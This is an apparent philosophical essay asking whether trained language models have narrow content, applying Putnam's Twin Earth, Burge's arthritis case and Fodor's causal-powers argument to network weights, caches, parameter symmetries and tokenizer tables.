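# Narrow Content and Two-Dimensional Semantics for Trained Neural Networks

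## Internal and external accounts of meaning, and what a trained network is

Narrow content is meaning that depends only on what a thinker is like inside, so any exact duplicate of the thinker shares it, regardless of the duplicate's surroundings or origin. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether human thoughts have narrow content, and the same issue arises for artificial neural networks, which engineers can copy exactly. A network's weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the network is in use. If two networks have identical weights but learned from the writings of different worlds, the question is whether their internal states must mean the same thing.

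The content of a state is what the state represents; for a belief, it is how things are if the belief is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of the belief that water is a liquid at room temperature, whose content is that a certain substance has a certain property under certain conditions. A belief's content gives it truth conditions, which are the ways the world could be that would make the belief true. A property is intrinsic if it does not depend on anything around the thing that has it. A penny's shape is intrinsic because any exact duplicate would have the same shape, but being in someone's pocket is not, because a duplicate could be in the street. Narrow content is content that a system's intrinsic properties completely determine. Broad content (some writers say "wide") depends partly on the system's surroundings, community or history.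 Internalists hold that what is inside the system determines content, and externalists deny this.

The encyclopedia suggests that most people who considered the matter would take all content to be narrow. Descartes seems to rely on this when he supposes that his perceptions and beliefs could be the same even if the world were nothing like he thinks it is. Two thought experiments from the 1970s persuaded many philosophers that some content is not narrow.

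### Water and arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, attacked a pair of assumptions that he found in traditional theories. One was that knowing what a word means consists in being in a certain psychological state. The other was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. He used "psychological state" in a narrow sense, for a state that doesn't presuppose the existence of anyone or anything besides the person in it. Being jealous of somebody is not a narrow state, because it requires that other person to exist.

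Putnam's story concerns Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that the liquid in its seas and rain clouds has a long chemical formula, abbreviated as XYZ. People there call it "water", and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same on both planets, and would correct themselves once they discovered the chemistry. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have discovered it. Oscar lives on Earth at that time, and his counterpart on Twin Earth matches him in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" was true of H2O in 1750, just as it is today, and that his twin's was true of XYZ. The two men are in the same narrow psychological state, yet their words have different extensions, so the two assumptions cannot both be true. Putnam gave up the first, concluding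 that "meanings" "just ain't in the head".

Putnam supports the claim about 1750 by arguing that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers around him call "water". Whether two liquids are the same is a scientific question, which may not be answered until much later. A speaker in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Eddy Zemach objected in 1976 that pointing at the liquid "around here" could not have isolated H2O before modern chemistry, and that Putnam merely stipulates that it did.

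Putnam was writing about words, and Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended his point to thought. Oscar's twin has never seen or heard of water, so he has no beliefs about it, although he has a belief that plays the same part in his mental life as Oscar's belief that water is wet.

The water case has a known flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so a man whose body contains XYZ instead is not an exact duplicate of Oscar. Putnam's other cases avoid this flaw. He admits that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet when he says "elm", the word is true of elms and not of beeches. A neural network also avoids the flaw, because its arithmetic does not involve water. Suppose that engineers on both planets start from the same initial weights and train their networks on letter-for-letter identical libraries, in the same order and by the same procedure. The trained weights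 will then be identical. The libraries would have to stop around 1750, because later texts would give different formulas for the liquid. If Putnam is right about Oscar, one network's states may concern H2O and the other's XYZ. Chalmers (2025) makes the general point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if externalism is correct, what an AI system believes or aims at probably depends on its environment as well as on its internal computational structure.

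The step from Oscar to the network needs a further premise, since Oscar drinks water and the network has only text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey several attempts to supply it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things in the world through the chains of use that connect human writers to those things, provided the model counts as part of the linguistic community. On Saul Kripke's original account of such chains, however, each new speaker must intend to use the word as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Jessica Pepp replies that mechanical repetition is enough.

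Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, varies the community rather than the chemistry. His argument has three steps. In the first, a patient has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. In the second step, the same man has the same bodily history, pains and inner speech, and hears and speaks the same word forms, up to the moment when he reports his fear. The only difference is that doctors, lexicographers and informed laymen around him also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. The third step is to conclude that the man in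 this second situation does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, because the word does not mean arthritis there and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion from anywhere else. He believes something different, which may well be true. Since everything inside him is the same in both situations, Burge attributes the difference in content to his social surroundings.

Burge's case applies to more kinds of words than Putnam's. Mohan Matthen, reviewing *Foundations of Mind*, a volume of Burge's essays, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that arthritis is not a natural kind. The word covers an assortment of diseases united only by a definition, so no hidden nature in the environment fixes its meaning the way H2O does for "water". Linguistic convention fixes it instead, including convention that the thinker has not grasped. Burge gives similar cases for sofas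 and contracts, and claims that almost any sort of word would work.

One of his stipulations is hard to meet for networks, though. The patient must have encountered nothing that would incline him for or against applying the word to his thigh. A model trained on much of the web has been trained on the dictionary entry many times, and two communities with different dictionaries would be unlikely to produce identical weights. The social argument therefore applies most easily to words whose disputed uses the training text doesn't settle.

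External factors can also bear on content in a third way, through a system's history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that lightning produces by accident in a swamp. On theories that tie content to evolutionary history, Swampman's states represent nothing, at least at first, even though they have the same causal organization as a person's. These theories appeal to history to explain how a representation can be wrong. Millière and Buckner explain that many philosophers ground error in function, so a state misrepresents when something other than what it is supposed to detect sets it off. A history of selection determines what the state is supposed to detect, and for a language model the relevant history would be its training. On that view, two networks with identical weights could differ in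 content because different pressures had shaped them, even if both now ran in the same environment.

### Three responses

Burge, Robert Stalnaker and Robert A. Wilson hold that nearly all content is broad, and they doubt that a narrow kind would be useful. According to Matthen, one of Burge's reasons is that spelling out a narrow content requires descriptive notions, which by the arthritis argument themselves depend on a wider environment.

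Gabriel Segal, Tim Crane and Kent Bach take the opposite view, that ordinary content is narrow and the thought experiments fail. Segal says the patient has a concept of his own, which he mistakenly attaches to the word "arthritis". Crane argues that the patient has the same contents in both communities because he has all the same behavioral dispositions in both. Burge concedes that someone who incompletely understands a notion "has some other content that more or less captures his understanding", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is then little reason to credit the man with thoughts about arthritis as well. That seems too quick, because the patient accepts the doctor's correction, as one would expect if he had meant arthritis from the start. Crane's side has to explain this deference some other way.

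Other philosophers accept what Putnam and Burge say about ordinary content but hold that there is also narrow content. Jerry Fodor argued for this position in the 1980s, and Chalmers holds that all mental states have both kinds. On this view, Oscar and his twin share narrow content but differ in broad content. The drawback is that everyday reports such as "he believes that water is wet" capture broad content, so narrow content needs its own definition, and its defenders have not agreed on one.

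Intuition alone is not enough to decide among these views, since experimental philosophers got conflicting answers when they asked people about cases of this sort. But the choice matters to anyone who tries to work out what a network represents by looking inside it. Chalmers, who would like researchers to be able to log an AI system's beliefs and goals as it runs, suggests several ways to handle externalism. The interpreter can take facts about the environment as part of the input, although some of these may be unknown. Or the log can record only narrow content, which Chalmers thinks may be enough for many purposes. As a compromise, the log can contain a description such as "the clear liquid around here" where the interpreter cannot say which liquid it is.

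### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model is an artificial neural network that assigns probabilities to the ways a text might continue. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, which is called its activation. Suppose a unit has two incoming connections with weights 2 and −1, and its function turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. If the numbers 3 and 1 arrive, its activation is 5. If 1 and 4 arrive, the weights are still 2 and −1, but the sum is −2 and the activation is 0.

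The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. During training the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token,

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

and an optimization procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so as to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the network gives a high probability to "be" when it receives "To be or not to". To write, it produces a token, adds the token to the text and runs again on the longer text.

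Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, which starts out the same wherever the token occurs. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to that vector, weighted by relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can make the vector for "it" reflect that the word refers to the class. Developers first train the model on text and code from the internet, often trillions of words, and then on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers. Both rounds change the model's weights. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the first round that a model only predicts tokens, since the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe it. For the same reason, the objective does not determine what the system's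 states are about.

### Standing and passing states

Philosophers distinguish standing (or "dispositional") beliefs, which a person has all the time, from passing (or "occurrent") judgments, which the person is making now. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Someone comparing medal tables judges that France has won more medals than Australia. In networks, Chalmers places standing attitudes in the weights and passing ones in the activations.

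Work from 2022, which Chalmers discusses, suggests what a standing state in the weights might be. Kevin Meng and colleagues found middle-layer activations in the model GPT-J that were important to its completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they altered the weights of the relevant layer, the model answered "Rome" and also advised anyone who wanted to see the tower to go to Rome. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not lead the model to mention the Eiffel Tower, so whatever they had changed was more fragile than a person's belief about where the tower stands.

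Calling every such state a belief, or even a representation, would beg the question. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) uses the neutral term "internal state", typically for things like the activations of a network's hidden units. On the most permissive notion it describes, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Stricter notions require that the information be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use, or that the state actually affect what the system does. Chalmers is willing to speak of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have, so that we can ask about content without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

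A transformer's weights are physically separate from its passing states. While processing a text, the transformer keeps certain vectors it has computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes the cache's contents as derived from the context and separate from the learned weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes what the parameters hold for the long term from a momentary "context state", the current tokens plus the cache, which does not automatically become long-term memory. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models as "memory-less functions", with the surrounding software managing state between calls.

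*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the relation between the two in one line:

$$S_{t+1} = T_\theta(S_t, x_{t+1}).$$

Here θ stands for the weights, S for the cache at a given step, and x for the next token. The rule T is deterministic, and chance enters only when the software samples the next token from the probabilities the model has computed. The weights and the network's architecture determine which state each input produces, but not which input arrives. Two instances (running uses of one set of weights, each on its own sequence of text) can therefore be in quite different passing states, and there is no passing state before any text arrives. How closely two systems must match to count as duplicates is a separate question.

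An input here is only a sequence of tokens. The person who typed it and the liquid that person had in mind are part of the network's surroundings. If a user on Earth and a user on Twin Earth type the same sentence about "water" into the twin networks, and random sampling produces the same reply, every activation will match. The question of narrow content for a trained network therefore has two parts. The first is whether the weights determine what a standing state represents, regardless of the training history and the world that the training text described. The second is whether, for each sequence of tokens, the weights determine what the resulting passing state represents, regardless of who supplied the tokens and what that person was talking about.

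## What counts as a duplicate of a trained language model

A claim that a network has narrow content is only as definite as the notion of a duplicate it relies on. The notion seldom causes trouble in the human case, because a human twin matches the original molecule for molecule and the skin marks where each of them ends. Engineers can copy a language model at several levels, and its boundaries are less obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a 2018 definition by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne, two critics of narrow content, that specifies what must match. They treat a thought as a particular state that occurs in an agent at a time. A way of assigning contents to thoughts is narrow if each content depends only on the thought's own qualitative properties and its relations to whatever else is going on in the agent. Applying this definition to a model requires deciding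 which properties count and where the agent ends.

### Weights, running state and hardware

On the loosest criterion, two machines are running duplicates of a model if they load the same weight file. They then share whatever standing states the model has, but they share passing states only if they have also received the same text.

A stricter duplicate also shares the running state, which consists of the text so far, the activations in the key-value cache, and the software's random seed. The weights and the text normally determine the cache, but the cache can also be edited directly. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind, which it calls preliminary. Beckmann and Butlin gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious. Then, without changing the weights or the transcript, they shifted the cached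 vectors for the AI's own turns, at layers 32 to 47, by about 15% along a direction associated with the ordinary assistant character. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. Two instances can therefore share their weights and text and still differ internally, so the cache has to match as well.

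The seed matters less, since it determines only which token the software picks next. That seems unlikely to affect what an instance's present states represent.

One could also require a duplicate to have the same physical machine state, down to every memory cell. This is closest to what philosophers imagine for human twins, but it fits models poorly. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, one processor can work on several conversations at once, so duplicating the processor would also duplicate other people's conversations. It could also miss part of the original conversation, since successive steps may run in New York, Texas and California. When a conversation moves, the new server usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin regard the rebuilt states as the same representations, because the same weights and text produce almost the same numbers.

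### Copies that nearly match

They differ slightly because computers round numbers at each step, so the order in which a machine adds them can change the sum. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in the common 16-bit format BF16 depends on which two are added first. They ran four models on twelve setups, varying the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size (how many prompts the machine handles together). The models always chose the most likely token, so there was no random sampling. For a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both figures were zero. Two runs diverged where one gave "know" a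 probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

The arithmetic itself is not random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results to the last bit. Outputs vary mainly because server load changes the batch size, according to a passage from it quoted in Willison (2025). In a test it reports, a thousand runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions with standard software, but only one once the calculation no longer depended on batch size. The differences can be small. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that OpenAI's service diverged at only a few token positions when the seed was fixed, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that probabilities can shift between runs without changing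 the chosen token.

So other customers' traffic can affect the activations in one's own conversation. This doesn't support externalism, because the traffic makes a difference by changing the activations, and runs with different activations are not duplicates. Putnam's XYZ is supposed to matter even when everything inside stays the same.

A quantized copy differs from the original even before it receives any text, because quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Yuan and colleagues give an example of how precision affects a number, in which 1.00012 becomes about 1.00012004 in 32 bits and exactly 1.0 in BF16. Quantization to eight or four bits is coarser still, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* lists it among the likely reasons why the same open-weight model performs differently at different providers. Strictly speaking, the quantized copy is another network,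 and the definition of narrow content doesn't limit how far its contents may depart from the original's. A theory that can be used to interpret models should tolerate a little rounding. But it can't tolerate an unlimited number of small changes, because enough of them can turn any set of weights into any other of the same shape.

### Different weights, same function

Two networks can also have different weights and compute exactly the same function. Take a tiny network whose input *x* is the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, and whose output *y* is the power needed to correct the temperature. It has two hidden units of the kind described earlier, which turn negative sums into zero and are known as ReLUs (rectified linear units). One has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 6, and the other has −1 and 4:

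$$y = 6\max(0, x) + 4\max(0, -x).$$

Now swap the two units, and then double the input weight of the unit that responds to warmth and halve its output weight.

| Version | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | Activations at x = 3 | y | Activations at x = −2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 6 | −1, 4 | 3, 0 | 18 | 0, 2 | 8 |
| Swapped | −1, 4 | 1, 6 | 0, 3 | 18 | 2, 0 | 8 |
| Swapped and rescaled | −1, 4 | 2, 3 | 0, 6 | 18 | 2, 0 | 8 |

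The network's output is unchanged for every input, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, and the halved output weight cancels the doubling. Swapping works with any activation function. Rescaling works with functions like the ReLU but not with S-shaped ones such as the sigmoid, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. Some ReLU networks have further symmetries, according to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019).

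Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, work out such symmetries for a complete language model. Its feed-forward units can trade places, and so can whole attention heads. Within a head, the attention scores depend only on the product of two sets of weights, for "queries" and "keys". In one dimension, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 give the same product as 4 and 1.5. The keys in the cache are then half as large, yet every probability is the same. (On real hardware the match holds only up to rounding, since swapping units changes the order of addition.)

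Swapping the units gives no reason to think the content differs, because "unit 2" is only a place in a list. Rescaling gives hardly any more reason. An activation of 6 in the rescaled network occurs exactly when an activation of 3 occurs in the original, and it contributes exactly as much to the output. If content depends on what causes a state, or on what the state then does, both activations represent a room that is three degrees too warm, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers can show the same temperature with different numbers.

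The answer is less clear for anyone who reads content from the distances between activations. In the original network, the inputs 1 and 3 produce activations that are 2 apart, and so do −2 and −4. After the rescaling, the warm pair is 4 apart and the cold pair is still 2 apart. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that two networks with one hidden layer and more units than they need can compute exactly the same function, yet have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity among their inputs. Someone who thinks geometry fixes content must accept that such networks differ in content or find a reason to prefer one set of weights. Theiss and colleagues describe conditions under which choosing the smallest weights singles out one geometry, but showing that small weights have anything to do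 with meaning would take a further argument.

The symmetries of neural networks also include adding units. If we give the temperature network a third unit that is active only when the room is more than ten degrees too warm, and set its output weight to zero, the network still computes the same function. But it now has a state that carries information about extreme heat, and the original has no counterpart. Computing the same function is therefore not enough to make two networks duplicates. Their internal states must also correspond one to one, as they do after a swap or a rescaling.

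### One set of weights, two tables

A language model receives its tokens as numbers, and a separate table in the tokenizer pairs each number with a string. Suppose the table pairs 417 with "elm" and 902 with "beech", and an engineer copies the trained system, keeping the weights the same but swapping these two entries. A user who types "elm" into the original and a user who types "beech" into the copy send the network the same number, and if the rest of the text is the same, every activation will be too. The same computation can then lead the original to print "elm has three letters", which is true, and the copy to print "beech has three letters", which is false.

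Only the table and the weights attached to the number 417 tie it to elms. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proves that renumbering the tokens leaves every probability the same if the weights for reading and writing them are rearranged to match, with no change to the layers in between. The engineer's copy lacks this rearrangement of weights. In practice, a new table can change far more of the entries. In *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026), the share of numbers that kept their old string after a tokenizer was trained afresh rounded to 0.0%. Using the old weights with such a table would turn ordinary prompts into nonsense, although the weights would still respond to any given sequence of numbers as before.

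If the table is part of the system, the original and the copy are not duplicates, and an internalist can give them different contents. If it is not, they are duplicates, and their narrow content cannot include which English word they are using. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that language models operate only on numerical identifiers, which is a reason to leave the table out. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the tokenizer "at the boundary of the system". The tokenizer is arguably like a person's ears, which a duplicate of the whole body would have but a duplicate of the brain alone would not.

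If the question is whether the weights alone fix meaning, the table has to count as part of the context, like the liquid on Twin Earth. Someone interested in a working chatbot may reasonably count the table as part of what is duplicated, but is then asking what the weights and the table fix together. Neither choice settles which tree the copy's output is about when it prints "beech". An externalist who looks to training history can say that 417 is still about elms, because texts about elms shaped its weights, and that the copy prints the wrong name for them. An externalist who looks to the copy's present readers can say that 417 is about beeches.

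The case depends on the weights processing 417 in a particular way. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) describes tokens as a model's semantic primitives, but it also discusses "lexinvariant" models, which have no fixed vector for any token and must infer each symbol's use from the surrounding text. Swapping two entries in the table would not change how such a model handled English.

### Model, instance or conversation

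What counts as internal also depends on what has the states. Chalmers discusses this in a paper on what people are talking to when they talk to language models. Beckmann and Butlin report his reasons for rejecting the model itself: it is an abstract function, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. He rejects any particular piece of hardware because conversations move between machines. A better candidate is a "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is a single cart even though machines around the world implement it.

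However, a service can switch models mid-conversation, so Chalmers settles on a "thread", a series of instances that each receive the conversational history of the one before (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the Simons Foundation's abstract of a talk by Chalmers, describes the result as a virtual entity bound to a conversation-based memory thread.

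Beckmann and Butlin reply that a new model cannot use the old one's cache. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the new line began. A second model that took over after "His hunger" would receive those two words without the plan, and might end the line with "habit". They conclude that a conversation with two models involves two successive minds. Congdon goes further and suggests that one could change models at every token and still get coherent text, so a thread, if there is one, exists only at the level of single tokens. Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates because he thinks a transcript and similar weights connect one step to the next too weakly for any subject to persist. Beckmann and Butlin respond to him by counting the connections that attention provides. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 of them, each carrying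 128 numbers.

The virtual instance seems the best choice for passing states, because it contains both the weights and the cache, on which the present activations depend. Two instances with different transcripts are then not duplicates, so a difference in their contents is no evidence for externalism. If the subject is instead the model, the transcript is part of its surroundings. The thread includes earlier models, but a duplicate at a given moment need not share them if they left behind only text. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates the mind in a character that a user sustains together with one or more models. A duplicate of that subject would have to include the user's contribution, so the weights could not fix its contents even if internalism were true.

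### How much each theory needs duplicates to share

Theories that identify a state's content with its conceptual role, meaning its part in inference and decision, can accept fairly loose duplicates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block's version disregards all causal relations except those that mediate inference, decision making and the like. Swapped and rescaled networks therefore count as duplicates, as do runs whose rounding errors never alter an inference. But Block's roles extend from sensory inputs to behavioral outputs, so anyone applying his theory to a language model has to decide whether its inputs are numbers or strings.

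Fodor's narrow contents are functions from contexts to truth conditions. Instances with the same weights and running state can share such a function if the table, the training history and the outside world are treated as part of the context. Loar and Segal want narrow content that has truth conditions on its own. If exchanging "elm" and "beech" in the table changes what would make a state true, they must count the table as part of the system.

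Chalmers' epistemic account identifies a thought's narrow content with how it divides complete hypotheses about the world into those consistent with it and those it rules out. Duplicates must agree on what would follow from each hypothesis by ideal reasoning, and swapping and rescaling don't change this. Each hypothesis also specifies who the thinker is and when the thought occurs, so applying the account requires deciding whether "I" refers to a model, an instance or a thread.

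Theories that derive content from conscious experience set the strictest requirement for duplicates. If experience depends on the hardware, two instances with identical weights and caches may not be duplicates because they run on different chips. According to the encyclopedia, if dualism is true, an exact duplicate must also share the thinker's nonphysical intrinsic properties. Copying a weight file would not guarantee that.

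## The argument from causal powers

Every theory of narrow content assumes that duplicates share some kind of content. The best-known argument that they must is in Jerry Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987). Fodor wanted to defend the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. According to *Jerry Fodor's Psychosemantics*, a discussion of the book, one of the main reasons for doubting that a science could keep this practice concerned supervenience, or whether mental differences require physical ones. If Oscar and his twin can have different beliefs while their brains match exactly, it is hard to see how the difference in belief could affect what their bodies do.

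The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks Fodor's argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mental states cause behavior by virtue of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers, its capacities to produce effects, are intrinsic to it, so duplicates have the same ones.
3. Broad content is not intrinsic, since Oscar and his twin differ in it.
4. Mental states must therefore have another kind of content, which duplicates share and which explains what they do.

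The premise about causal powers is the controversial one. One argument for it is that causes act locally, so the liquid in the lakes can influence what Oscar does only by influencing Oscar. Another is that comparisons of power have to hold the surroundings constant. An astronaut who easily lifts a hundred-kilogram weight on the Moon is not thereby stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. Likewise, Oscar has no special power to obtain H2O. He gets it from the tap because he lives on Earth, and his twin would get it there too.

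Fodor adds an analogy, which Egan (1991) examines in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* He defines every particle in the universe as an H-particle while one of his dimes is heads up, and as a T-particle while it is tails up. He can then change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime. He says a physics that used these categories would be "mad", because being an H-particle makes no difference to what a particle can do. He thinks a psychology that put the twins' thoughts into different categories would make the same mistake.

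One might object that the twins behave differently, since Oscar asks for water and his twin, making the same sounds, asks for XYZ. Fodor replies that brain states also produce behavior, so the same reasoning would put the twins' brains in different states, which is absurd because the brains are identical. Egan answers with an example of two identically built telephone answering machines. One, sold to single people, tells callers "I love you". The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and gives the hotel's name, which sounds the same. A linguist can say that the messages differ and an engineer can say that the machines are of the same kind without contradicting each other. But as Egan points out, this doesn't prove that the twins' mental states differ. Fodor's opponents would have to show that different mental states explain the different behavior better than different surroundings do.

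Egan also disagrees with Fodor about what is wrong with H-particles. Scientists often classify things by their relations, but classifying particles by the state of a coin explains nothing that ordinary physics doesn't already explain. Whether broad content also fails to explain anything further depends on what psychologists use it for, and a general principle about causes can't settle that.

### Burge's replies and the dispute over vision

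Fodor thought that if the liquid on Twin Earth could change a thinker's mind without changing his brain, it would have to do so by a "crazy" causal mechanism. Egan replies that Fodor's opponents propose no such mechanism. They hold that the environment affects how we classify the twins' states, and classifying a state does not act on it. Burge had already drawn this distinction in a 1986 paper, writing that "causation is local" but that the categories can still presuppose facts about the surroundings. Egan adds examples from other sciences. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by their origins. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved today from other ancestors, biologists would call them a new species.

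Burge also questions the rule that one must compare causal powers in the same surroundings. An organ could be just like a heart but have the function of pumping waste. If a surgeon swapped the two, each would do the other's job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge holds that it would still be reasonable to distinguish them, because we usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. This seems right as a description of physiology, but it leaves open whether psychologists have a similar reason to distinguish Oscar from his twin.

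Burge thought that one part of psychology, the theory of vision, classifies mental states partly by their relations to the environment. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) explains how the visual system recovers three-dimensional shapes from flat images. An image alone is compatible with many shapes, so the system relies on assumptions that are true of our world. One of them, proposed by Shimon Ullman, is that a moving pattern that could come from a rigid body does come from one. Ullman proved that if the body is rigid, three views of four points not in one plane are enough to determine its structure.

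Burge argues that Marr identifies visual states by what they represent, and identifies what they represent by what normally causes them. If different objects, and perhaps different laws of optics, produced exactly the same patterns in a person's eyes and nerves, her visual states would represent other things, although nothing in her would be different. So Marr's theory classifies states partly by the environment.

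Segal denies that normal causes in our environment fix a visual state's content. If a certain thin dark line comes from cracks in our world and from shadows in another, the visual state might represent something general enough to cover both. Egan finds such contents implausible because they would have to include every possible normal cause as an alternative. She thinks a plain description of the line in the image would explain just as much.

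Her own answer is that content is not part of Marr's theory. If we moved the person to the other environment, the person's visual system would still compute the same functions by the same steps, so Marr's theory would still be true of it. The items in Marr's earliest stage of processing are blobs and line endings in the image, not objects in the scene. Talk of edges and surfaces helps readers follow the theory, as a familiar model helps students follow the physics of the atom, and it shows why the system works well in our world.

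This is of limited help to anyone who wants narrow content, since Egan defends internal classification by leaving content out. Internal classification is easy to confuse with narrow content because this literature uses "individualism" for the view that duplicates belong in the same psychological categories. *Individualism Computation and Perceptual Content* points out that this view doesn't require the classified states to have contents. On the majority view, as *Content Computation and Externalism* describes it, computational theories refer only to the syntax of mental representations, their form as opposed to their meaning. Egan concludes that the right categories depend on the purpose. Someone studying the mechanism behind an ability will usually classify by what is inside, but a social psychologist explaining how people act in a particular setting usually won't.

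### A test for relational powers

Even in 1987 Fodor accepted that some relational properties affect causal powers. Being a planet is one, because a planet follows an orbit and a duplicate lump of rock somewhere else may not. *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws* (Crawford 2003) argues that Fodor conflated two claims: that sciences classify things by their causal powers, and that causal powers depend only on a thing's internal structure. The planet example fits the first claim but refutes the second. To keep his conclusion, Fodor needed a reason to think that broad content, unlike being a planet, does not affect causal powers.

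In "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content" (1991), Fodor proposed a test for whether a difference between two causes is a difference in causal power. If the difference leads to a difference in their effects, it counts only if the connection is not a conceptual truth, something that follows from the concepts alone. Thoughts about water lead to drilling for water, and thoughts about XYZ lead to drilling for XYZ. But it is a conceptual truth that thoughts which differ only in this way have effects which differ in this way, so broad content fails the test. By contrast, astronomers had to discover that planets move in ellipses, so the connection between being a planet and moving in an ellipse is not a conceptual truth.

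Stich found a counterexample to the first version. If water is President Bush's favorite drink, then thoughts about water lead to actions that concern Bush's favorite drink, and this is not a conceptual truth. Fodor therefore also excluded properties that the effect has merely because it is a water action, because the concepts alone guarantee that whatever is true of water actions is true of what a water thought produces. By contrast, if thinking about topology gives people headaches, then it causes something painful, but the concept of topology doesn't guarantee that thinking about it will hurt.

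Lynne Rudder Baker's *Content and Context* (1994) offers a counterexample. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but in another community the word covers only jadeite. Two duplicates, one from each community, appear on matching quiz shows, where each is shown a piece of nephrite and answers "The stone is jade". The English speaker's answer is true, so she wins the grand prize and retires, while her duplicate, whose answer is false, goes back to a dreary job. Their beliefs differ in broad content, and no conceptual truth connects a belief's truth conditions with winning a quiz, so the difference passes Fodor's test.

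The example is less damaging than it looks. Up to the moment of the verdict everything inside the contestants is the same, and the hosts' rules seem to explain the rest. If the contestants had traded places just before the show, the English speaker would probably have lost. Baker anticipates a demand to compare the two in the same surroundings, and argues that any version strict enough to exclude broad content would exclude being a planet too, since a planet moved far enough from its star stops orbiting it. Fodor then has no principled way to admit the one and exclude the other. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) likewise maintains that he interprets his own condition inconsistently, and that no single interpretation gives him the results he wants. (He later stopped treating narrow content as important for psychology.)

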